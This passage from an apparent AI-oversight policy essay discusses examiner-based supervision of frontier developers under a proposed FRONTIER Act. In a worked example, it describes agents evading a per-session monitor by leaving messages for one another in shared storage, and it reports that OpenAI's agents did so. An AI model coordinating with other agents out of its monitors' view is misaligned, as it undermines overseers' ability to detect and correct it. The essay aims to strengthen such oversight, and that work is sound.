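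A harder objection is that officials could use their discretion to punish companies they dislike. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, forcing the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Wills acknowledges the danger of arbitrary decisions but thinks careful design and hiring can contain it. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection because a final emergency order would have to include the facts and reasons behind it and the conditions for lifting it. Leicht's plan offers the least protection because it initially relies on phone calls from the White House. Leicht himself calls this arrangement objectionable but thinks it may be the only one available.

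Cost is a weaker objection. In 2014, the New York Fed assigned about 21 people to each of its largest firms. Doing the same at five AI developers would take 105 examiners, or $105 million a year at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. Five developers that just met the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold would together spend about $16.7 billion a year on AI, so the examiners would add about 0.6% to that spending.

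Finding 105 qualified people would be much harder. Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a group that can do the whole job, and METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some experts despite lower pay. Until there are more experts, an agency will have to be selective about where it sends the ones it has.

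### Joining reports and access

Suppose Ashby AI, the fictional developer, reports six cases of interference with monitoring in 100,000 sessions one quarter and none in 160,000 the next. If nothing had changed, each of the six cases would have had a 100/260 chance of falling in the first quarter. The chance that all six did would be (100/260)⁶, or about 0.3%.

Either Ashby fixed the problem or its monitor stopped detecting it, and the form can't show which. So an examiner visits, asks for the record of changes to the monitor, and talks to the engineer who made them. She learns that Ashby switched to a cheaper monitor that reads each agent's session separately, so it misses agents that leave messages for one another in shared storage, as OpenAI's agents did.

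The visit suggests adding two fields to the form for every developer. One would record when the monitor last changed, so that officials could compare its detection rate before and after. The other would record whether supposedly isolated agents can write to any storage that other agents can read. Until the form changed, examiners could raise both subjects on visits to Ashby's rivals.

The FRONTIER Act already contains most of what this would require. Commerce would have to review every internal-use summary that a large developer filed, and could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a significant change in risk. But it couldn't order one at a smaller developer that files the same summaries. The bill also doesn't require Commerce to act on a worrying summary. To avoid a repeat of Silicon Valley Bank, Congress could require Commerce to either order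 an assessment or explain in writing why it hadn't.

Some visits should be random, because developers would otherwise soon learn which figures trigger a visit. If every unremarkable quarterly filing had a 25% chance of leading to a visit, a developer that filed false but ordinary-looking figures for a year would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being visited at least once. Five developers would receive about five random visits a year in total.
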